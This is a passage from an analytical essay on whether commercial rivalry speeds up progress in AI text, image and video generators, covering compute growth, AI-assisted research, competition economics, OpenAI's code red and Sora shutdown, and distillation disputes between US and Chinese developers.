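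| Without rivalry, efficiency also slower | 2.5× | 2.5× | 6.25× | 16.3 months |

Ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so the ratio of the pace of progress without rivalry to the pace with it is ln 7.5 / ln 12, or 0.81. Progress without rivalry would therefore be about 19% slower. After five years, developers without rivals would have less than a tenth of the compute they would have had with rivals, but they would still have made 81% of the progress.

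In the last row, progress is 26% slower if efficiency gains depend on scale, or if companies also do less research without competitors close behind. These estimates depend on the 2.5, which nobody can observe because it describes spending in a world that didn't happen.

### Other explanations for faster progress

Reasoning training, higher spending and AI-assisted research could each have caused the faster improvement of text models since 2024, so it may have little to do with rivalry. Rivalry could still have caused any of these, for instance if a company spends more because it fears being overtaken, but showing this requires separate evidence.

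The timing supports reasoning models as the cause, but Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within the same few months. Developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more compute to run them. The benchmark trends can't separate the effects of these changes. The measured gains were concentrated in mathematics and code, which makes reinforcement learning a more likely cause than something that should have improved everything, such as larger budgets.

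Higher spending is a weaker explanation for why progress sped up. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute goes back to 2020, and growth by the same factor every year produces a steady pace on a logarithmic scale. For progress to speed up, training compute would have had to grow faster than before or become more useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new chip capacity has grown more slowly since 2024 than during a surge in 2023.

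An unusually large training run could still cause a jump in ability. Todd suspects this happened with Anthropic's Mythos, which cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor and may therefore be about five times as large. Such a jump makes gains arrive earlier than they otherwise would, but a company can't keep enlarging its models at that rate.

gw's account of the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, that the company was catching up, is similar. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Ordinary human research and unused compute may have built up over those years until the company could apply both together. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it.

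### AI that helps to build AI

AI models do a growing share of the work at the companies that make them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher made modest use of coding agents in January but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Together, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October these agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the difficult coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

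Doubling the success rate doesn't double the pace of research. If agents speed up a share s of the work by a factor f, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/f).

If agents do half of a job ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if that half took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. OpenAI expects compute and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents did. Each OpenAI researcher also ran more experiments than before, but they had much more compute to run them on.

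Researchers' productivity matters only in combination with compute. Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Todd prefers an outside estimate of 1.6 times and calculates that this would raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of about 1.2. If the pace is proportional to labour productivity raised to some power, the 1.6 and 1.2 figures imply a power of about 0.39. A fourfold increase in productivity would then raise the pace by a factor of 1.7, which fits Anthropic's view that the pace would less than double.

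METR researcher Kwa (2026) reached a higher figure from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day into its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. This holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

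METR has also tested agents on research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. It then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but once the budget passed a few thousand dollars, people would have achieved more with the same money. The agents worked alone, so the test may miss much of their value as assistants.

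The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

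METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. But the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

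Unreleased models also matter to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But competition keeps outsiders from checking the whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

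AI assistance probably explains a good part of Anthropic's recent speed, but it explains the change in 2024 poorly. The median OpenAI researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and METR thinks other factors contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. These sources don't show whether agents have sped up work on images or video, because Anthropic's index measures language models and OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation.

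If AI speeds up research, it also magnifies the effect of other drivers. Suppose a rival's launch prompts a company to finish its next model two months early. The company's researchers then get a better assistant two months early, so the model after that may also arrive sooner. A little competitive pressure could therefore have a large effect later, which would appear in growth accounting mostly as better algorithms.

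### One developer with every chip

If a single developer owned all of today's AI chips and employed everyone who now works at the competing laboratories, would generators improve more slowly?

At first they might improve faster. The developer could do one large training run instead of the smaller ones that several companies do now, and no team would have to rediscover what another already knew. In the hypothetical above, three equal companies that pooled their compute would triple the size of the largest run. That equals ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, of a year's progress, which is about five months.

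A head start does not make later progress faster, though. If the developer then bought chips more slowly because it had no close competitors, and its effective compute grew 7.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold, the competitive world would overtake it after about 28 months.

Rivalry therefore speeds progress only if a developer without rivals would invest so much less, or use its resources so much less well, that the loss would outweigh the savings from working together. Competing companies have spent enormous sums, but a monopolist that expected the same profits might have spent as much, so their spending doesn't show that rivalry speeds progress. Nor does the waste of duplicated work rule it out, because three separate teams may try three different ideas where a single management would have backed one, and the best idea may be one that it would have rejected.

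In the short term, rivalry can only change who uses the existing chips and what they use them for. Over several years, it can also change how many chips manufacturers make.

### Rivals also follow progress

Even if progress always sped up when rivalry increased, this would not show which caused the other. Fast progress makes a market look valuable, so investors fund new companies and governments start to worry about falling behind. Better models also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on compute. Todd estimated in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

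Among reasoning models, for example, DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-mini. A chart with one point per year would show more competition and faster progress arriving together, even though the jump in progress came with o1-mini, so R1 can't have caused it. R1 may have affected what OpenAI did next, but only evidence from after R1's release can show that.

A third factor can also affect both rivalry and the pace of improvement. Cheaper chips speed up training and make it easier for a new company to enter, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

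### Evidence that could separate cause from effect

The best evidence would come from a change in rivalry that had nothing to do with how fast generators were improving. Government policies sometimes come close to this. Export controls, for example, restrict Chinese but not American developers' access to advanced chips. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after such a rule, but they have to allow for companies that stockpile chips beforehand and for the possibility that the government acted because progress had already sped up.

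The arrival of a strong new rival can also test whether competition drives improvement. If it does, established companies should spend more on research than they had planned, or improve their models faster than their earlier trend. The most useful records are budgets and hiring plans from before the rival appeared, though companies seldom publish them. A price cut or a hurried launch is weaker evidence, since neither requires a better model.

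Delays can also help test whether competition drives the pace of improvement. When a leader holds back a model, rivals that were mainly trying to keep up with it can slow down, but those following their own plans have no reason to. Researchers also need to know where the freed resources went, because slowing one model need not slow a company's research as a whole. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its Astra models. In the following week, the compute allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what they lost. By OpenAI's figures, the total fell by about 2%.

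Comparing text, images and video can help rule out causes they share. A larger supply of chips should help all three, while fiercer competition among video companies should mainly speed up video. The three media have no common scale, so it is more useful to compare when each one sped up. Progress in image generators seemed to slow in 2024, just as text models sped up. This suggests a cause specific to text, such as reasoning training, more than a general rise in competition or spending. The evidence is weak, because the apparent slowdown depends largely on the rating of Midjourney v6.

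## Commercial rivalry

The argument that rivalry between companies speeds up progress has three premises:

1. Competitors threaten the revenue that a leading company earns or hopes to earn.
2. The threat makes the company put more money and compute into research than it otherwise would.
3. The extra research makes the frontier rise faster.

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes companies do more research. They mostly had factories and patents in mind, but companies that build generators face similar incentives.

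### What a monopolist has to lose

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. The invention lowers a product's unit cost from c to c′. The monopolist's profit rises from P to P′, a gain of P′ − P. The inventor had no earlier profit to lose, so a large invention brings in the whole of P′. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

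Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 60 to 10. Before the invention, a monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units for a profit of 400. Afterwards it charges 55, sells 45 units and earns 2,025, a gain of 1,625. In a competitive industry, the inventor can charge producers a royalty of 45 a unit, which also leads to a price of 55, and collect 2,025 in royalties.

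If a smaller invention lowers the cost only to 40, the royalty can't exceed 20, because producers would otherwise go back to the old method. The inventor earns 800, while a monopolist would gain 500. The incentive is stronger under competition in both cases, by 60% for the smaller invention but only 25% for the larger one. A monopolist may therefore neglect small improvements and still pursue a breakthrough.

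Google was in something like the monopolist's position when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A chatbot that answers questions replaces searches that already earned Google money, whereas OpenAI had no search business to lose. According to Fortune (2025), Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and its chief executive warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of Search.

Arrow's monopolist also faces no threat from newcomers, because nobody else in the industry can invent. Arrow treated a company with a temporary lead, which rivals could end with their own inventions, as closer to the competitive case. OpenAI was more like that company than like the monopolist during GPT-4's long lead.

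The theory applies less neatly to a new generator than to a cheaper way of making an old product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when a new product competes with the one it improves on. In one of its models, a monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer if and only if the new product is of higher quality. The newcomer has to compete on price with the old product's seller, whereas the monopolist sets both prices. A company that sells last year's best generator may therefore have good reason to build a better one even if it has no rival.

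### Profits and the inverted U

In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that companies with some market power are good innovators. Their profits pay for research, and they can expect to keep the rewards of an innovation for a while. Competition that pushes prices down to cost removes both.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both sides. They matched patents to the accounts of 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited. Their measure of competition, c, was 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so a value of 1 means that companies sell at cost. They then fitted the curve

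expected patents = exp(a + 387.46c − 204.55c²),

where a stands for differences between industries and years. The curve is an upside-down U. It peaks at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55), or about 0.947, which is a margin of roughly 5% and close to the median of the data. By this formula, an industry with a 10% margin produces about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer.

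Aghion and colleagues explain the shape by how close the companies are to one another. When two companies are level, fierce competition leaves both with low profits, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A company that is far behind earns little anyway, so competition mainly reduces what it would earn after catching up, which gives it less reason to try. As competition increases, more industries have a clear leader and a follower, and the discouraging effect on followers starts to outweigh the incentive to get ahead.

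Successful innovators can also drive out their rivals, which would make the level of competition a result of innovation. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by British privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority, and found a similar curve. They also found an inverted U when they used research spending instead of patents, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. The argument about generators depends on competition affecting research spending, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that competition affects patents.

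The inverted U has had a large influence on later research, which Griffith and Van Reenen review in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. But it is hard to place AI companies on the curve. OpenAI's stated goal in 2025 was to break even by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). A company that loses money has a c above 1, the value for perfect competition, but its loss may come more from heavy investment than from low prices. Investors have also funded research that profits don't cover, so Schumpeter's point about funding matters less while they expect large profits later.

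### Races and breakthroughs

Economists also model innovation as a patent race, in which the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Suppose that a laboratory working alone would need 24 months on average to make a discovery, with the same chance of success every month. If n such laboratories work independently, the first success comes after an average of 24/n months. A second laboratory brings the discovery forward by a year. A fourth brings it forward by only two months, from eight to six, but still has a one-in-four chance of the prize. Companies may therefore keep joining the race even when they add little speed, and each month saved takes more additional laboratories than the last.

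In that example, every new laboratory brings its own resources. When the supply of chips is fixed, the effect of rivalry depends on whether dividing them among several laboratories speeds up improvement.

Suppose there are 100 units of compute, and the number of breakthroughs a laboratory makes per year is the square root of its compute. One laboratory with all 100 units makes 10 breakthroughs a year. Four laboratories with 25 units apiece make 5 each, or 20 in total. Dividing the compute doubles the output because each additional unit adds fewer breakthroughs to a laboratory's total than the one before.

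Four laboratories lose their advantage over a single one if they all try the same ideas, because they then find the same 5 breakthroughs, half as many as the single laboratory. They also lose it if a breakthrough needs more than 25 units, since none of the four can make one. If a breakthrough needs at least 40 units, the best arrangement is two laboratories with 50 units each, which would make about 14 breakthroughs. The ideal number of competitors can therefore fall as research gets more expensive.

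A single laboratory could also make all 20 breakthroughs by splitting into four teams, if its management let them pursue different ideas.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the aim was to speed up the models' improvement, Fortune (2025) reported.

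OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date. According to The American Bazaar, Altman promised in the memo to release a reasoning model the following week that already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

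GPT-5.2 therefore shows what OpenAI could do before the alarm. On OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, the model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models were closer on outside tests. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that they tied on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and Epoch AI's September 2026 data put them 0.2 points apart.

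If the code red created new capability, it should appear in later models. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's main models gained 3.3 points in the 126 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, or 9.6 points a year, and another 7.8 points in the 210 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 13.6 a year. This increase is in the expected direction but is much too small to rely on. The two rates would be equal if Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2 were only 0.9 points too low, and the margins of error are several times wider than that. OpenAI's researchers also used coding agents much more in 2026, which could have sped up their work without any pressure from Google.

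The code red moved people and compute towards ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not say that it had increased the total. The effect of such a move can be modest. Suppose that effective compute grows twelvefold a year and that the code red permanently gave the core models 20% more of it than they would otherwise have had. OpenAI would then reach each later level about 27 days sooner (ln 1.2 / ln 12, or about 7% of a year), but its models would not improve any faster after that.

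Some of the projects that Altman postponed, including advertising, were supposed to bring OpenAI closer to breaking even. Delaying them left less revenue for later research, which is Schumpeter's worry about competition. The delay was probably short, because Altman soon said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The smaller threat doesn't weaken the argument about rivalry, because companies act on what they expect.

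### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in images

Competition in image generation shows more clearly how many users a rival can win. OpenAI gained 100 million users in a week when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *The new ChatGPT Images is here*. Google responded in August with Nano Banana. Monthly users of its Gemini app rose from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI releases new image model*. Nano Banana Pro followed on 20 November and could write legible text inside pictures, which image generators had struggled with for years.

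Altman's memo listed image generation among the things to improve, according to iphonewalle's *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 on 16 December. It had planned the release for January but brought it forward to compete with Google, according to a PCWorld report cited in IndiaNIC's *OpenAI Counters Google with Accelerated Visual AI Release*. Cripps's *OpenAI Accelerates Image Generator Launch to Counter Google's AI Lead* also says the launch came weeks early.

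If these reports are right, rivalry gave people a slightly better image generator a few weeks sooner. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* reports that the two models performed equally well on complex prompts. GPT Image 1.5 scored 5 points higher on Artificial Analysis's scale, so people would choose its picture about 51% of the time.

The large gain came in April 2026 with GPT Image 2, which scored 66 points above GPT Image 1.5. Its knowledge appears to end in December 2025, according to ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026). If so, OpenAI was still working on it after the code red began, so the code red is more likely to have improved this model than GPT-5.2. But OpenAI may have planned to release the same model that month anyway.

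Microsoft became the closest challenger on Arena when it announced MAI-Image-2.6 on 10 August, and OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 a month later. Microsoft's announcement may not have prompted that release, because by 11 August visitors to Arena had already tried an anonymous image generator that marked its pictures with an OpenAI watermark. People guessed that it was GPT Image 2.5, tuned from the same base as GPT Image 2. OpenAI can't have built that model in a day, though it could have anticipated Microsoft's progress.

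The best image generators improved faster while the contest for the lead was close. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Google and OpenAI took the lead from each other three times, and the top rating on Artificial Analysis's scale rose by 71 points. In the next five months, OpenAI had a clear lead and the top rating rose by only 24 points. However, GPT Image 2 alone contributed 47 of the 71 points, and it also ended the close contest. It is therefore at least as plausible that this large improvement created the clear lead as that the close contest caused the improvement.

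### Spending as a response to rivals

OpenAI has raised far more money as its competitors have grown stronger. In late 2024 it had just raised $6.6 billion, according to Fortune. By March 2026 its latest funding round had reached more than $120 billion (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*), about 18 times as much.

Rivalry is only one possible reason for raising money to buy chips. In late 2024 OpenAI complained that it could hardly find enough computing power for its growing number of users. A company without competitors would also have wanted more chips to serve those users, and might have raised the money more easily because investors would have been less afraid of losing it to a rival. A funding round pays for running existing models as well as for research.

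The code red is better evidence than the funding rounds because OpenAI changed its plans within weeks of a rival's success. However, it shows only that OpenAI moved resources.

### Why OpenAI dropped Sora

When compute is scarce, giving more of it to one kind of generator can leave less for another. On 24 March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue its video generator, Sora, as an app and through its API. A spokesperson cited the need to focus and the growing demand for compute, and said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

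OpenAI gave up its plan to put Sora into ChatGPT. The company said in an internal memo that it needed the compute more urgently for its core priorities, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the decision came six months after the Sora app's launch and ended a partnership in which Disney had agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. PC Gamer's *OpenAI discontinues Sora video generation app* describes a wider move from video towards productivity software.

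These accounts establish that OpenAI took compute away from video products, but they are less clear about whether rivalry was the reason. Competition from Google and Anthropic may have made compute more valuable in text and coding. Field's industry sources thought Sora was falling behind other video generators. If so, OpenAI may have given up, as Aghion and colleagues expect a discouraged follower to do. But Field also reports that Sora used a massive amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and even a monopolist short of chips might have closed such a product.

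Sora 2 Pro was close behind the best video generator in Arena's votes in early March, so Sora looks less like a laggard. ByteDance and Google kept advancing the state of the art after OpenAI withdrew, so its exit clearly did not stop progress in video, though the field might have advanced further if OpenAI had stayed.

If competition in text generation did contribute to the decision, commercial rivalry can slow progress in one medium while speeding it up in another. Evidence that competition from a rival improved OpenAI's text models would then not show how rivalry affects generators as a whole.

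### Objections

Competing companies hide their discoveries. Stanford HAI observes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. In the example with 100 units of compute, four laboratories make a total of 20 breakthroughs, but if they share nothing, each can use only its own 5. The best model would contain half as many breakthroughs as one built by a single laboratory with all 100 units.

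But secrecy is seldom complete. Arrow pointed out that using information in a product reveals part of it, and that people take knowledge with them when they change jobs. If each laboratory learns a share s of what the other three discover, it has 5 + 15s breakthroughs, so competition does better than the single laboratory once s is more than a third. Nobody has measured that share for generators, but DeepSeek overtook OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months, so at least one important method did not stay with one company for long.

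Duplicated work is a related problem, because a company that doesn't know about a rival's failed experiment may repeat it. In the example, the four laboratories would still do better than one unless at least half of their 20 breakthroughs were duplicates. Arrow thought a wide variety of studies was important at the start of a line of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that the less promising ones should drop out as results come in. This depends on every project learning from the others, so secrecy makes duplication worse.

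Rivals may also compete on speed and price without advancing the frontier of quality. GPT Image 1.5 was up to four times as fast as its predecessor and 20% cheaper, but barely better than Google's model. GPT Image 2.5 took less than half as long as GPT Image 2 at the same price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). Lower costs can still lead to better models later, because a company that can generate pictures more cheaply can afford to run a larger model or produce more samples for reinforcement learning.

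The defence is weaker for effort aimed at leaderboards. Microsoft AI calls its image programme a "hill-climbing machine" and reported MAI-Image-2.6's improvement in Arena points. Training a model to please Arena's voters may also please other users, but it does little to improve abilities that voters don't notice.

Finally, fierce competition may eventually reduce competition. In standard economic models, it lowers the profits a new company can expect, so fewer companies enter. The cost of training a leading generator discourages entry further, and the companies that remain could end up under little pressure from one another.

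So far, the leaders have not been safe from new challengers. Microsoft reached second place in images with its own models. In text, Meta's Arena results had been flat since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but its Muse Wonder was fourth in late November 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives the model 1,512 points. Both companies are among the richest in the world, so their success shows only that wealthy companies can still catch up. This is less than Arrow's competitive case requires, but it may be enough to keep the leaders under pressure.

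### How close the leaders are

In March 2026 the best text models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena. At that gap, voters would choose the top model over the fourth only 53% of the time. A year earlier the top four had been 97 points apart, and voters would have chosen the top model 64% of the time. Stanford HAI concludes that the leading models are becoming hard to distinguish and that companies may have to compete more on cost and reliability.

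The leaders were still close in the last week of November, when Google's best model had 1,527 points, Meta's 1,512 and Anthropic's 1,507. Claude Opus 4.6, which had led in March with 1,503 points, still had the same score. The top score had therefore risen by only 24 points in more than eight months, even though the leading companies were closer together than in 2025.

Text models improved much more than this suggests, since the top ECI score stayed close to its trend. Some of the clustering comes from Arena's focus on everyday chat, where a stronger model may not give a noticeably better answer. In the same week, Arena's separate ranking of agents, which carry out longer tasks, gave Anthropic's best model a net improvement score of 27.4%, compared with 18.3% for Google's best.

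Aghion and colleagues' theory gives another reason not to treat closeness between companies as a sign of fast improvement. When competition is weak, companies that are level have little reason to pull ahead, so a tight cluster could result from weak competition as easily as from intense competition. Their model therefore predicts that more competition increases the average gap between leaders and followers, and their British data support this.

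Competition is likely to have more effect when companies are technologically level. Aghion and colleagues found that the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation is steeper in industries whose companies are close together, so a change in competition can raise or lower innovation more there.

Text models offer one comparison between a leader with close rivals and a leader without them. The ECI frontier did not rise during GPT-4's long lead and began to rise again after Claude 3 Opus ended that lead. OpenAI may have relaxed until a rival caught up, or it may have needed more than a year to build a better model than GPT-4. In the second case, Claude 3 Opus came out just before improvements that were already in development.

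## Open-weight and closed models

Leading developers compete partly with models that anyone can download. These open-weight models may affect the pace of progress by helping followers catch up, pushing leaders to move faster, or making leading less profitable and so discouraging investment. Most of the evidence is about followers catching up, which shortens their lag but doesn't by itself make the best models better.

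### How followers copy leaders

The most direct shortcut is to build on another developer's weights, as MiniMax did when it used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in H3. Developers also adopt each other's published methods. DeepSeek, for example, described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each question several times and learns from how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average. That average replaces the second model that older methods typically needed to estimate the expected score, so GRPO saves compute for anyone who adopts it.

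Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

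Copying has limits, though. A follower that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they can't be learning most of what they need from other developers. Epoch AI also notes that leaders copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. Sharing methods may therefore improve the best models without helping followers catch up.

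### How much distillation saves

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. A closed teacher usually reveals only the text, but an open-weight teacher also reveals the probability it gave to every possible token. The student can then minimise

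−Σ q(x) ln p(x),

where q(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and p(x) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "large" 60%, "big" 30% and "vast" 10%. A sample of its text shows only one of these words, while the weights show all three probabilities, so the student learns more from each example.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much ability can pass to a smaller model. Epoch AI compares R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs:

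| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices. The smallest student model kept most of R1's score on MATH but only slightly more than a third of its score on AIME, and on GPQA it scored less than nine points above guessing. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude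 less to reach their MATH scores.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open language model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI distilled from a larger model, only 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls its estimate a weak guess because some of the evidence is in tokens and some is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

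Distilling R1 can take little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough, and one pass over them takes a student with 32 billion parameters about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. The saving came from combining two open-weight models, R1 and a student that Alibaba had already pretrained.

Many makers of open-weight models have around a tenth of the leaders' compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, that puts them about 11 months behind. If distillation reduced the compute they needed threefold, the lag would fall to about six months, and a fivefold reduction would cut it to a little over three. Distillation could therefore shorten the lag a great deal without closing it, but it can't replace all of a follower's own reinforcement learning.

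### Anthropic's accusations

Distillation doesn't require open weights, because a developer can also pay to use a closed model and train on its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this secretly, against Anthropic's terms of service. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, of which more than 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

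Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

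The three campaigns differed greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Moonshot would have collected 26 billion and DeepSeek only 1.2 billion, less than a third of the number needed to distill R1. Distillation from Claude is therefore a much better explanation for MiniMax's progress than for DeepSeek's, unless the grades were unusually valuable.

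In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to hold back China's technology, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

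Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, then alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

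Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June and Kimi K3 to 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot can't have pretrained K3 on Fable 5's outputs in that time, but it could have added them late in training. Xian's reply is therefore a strong argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but a weak one against the idea that Fable 5 improved K3.

In September several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of the month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

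Much of this dispute is about whether distillation is legitimate, which doesn't affect how much it helps followers. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and other records, and matched some of them to senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also supports export controls, which these accusations help to justify. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry.

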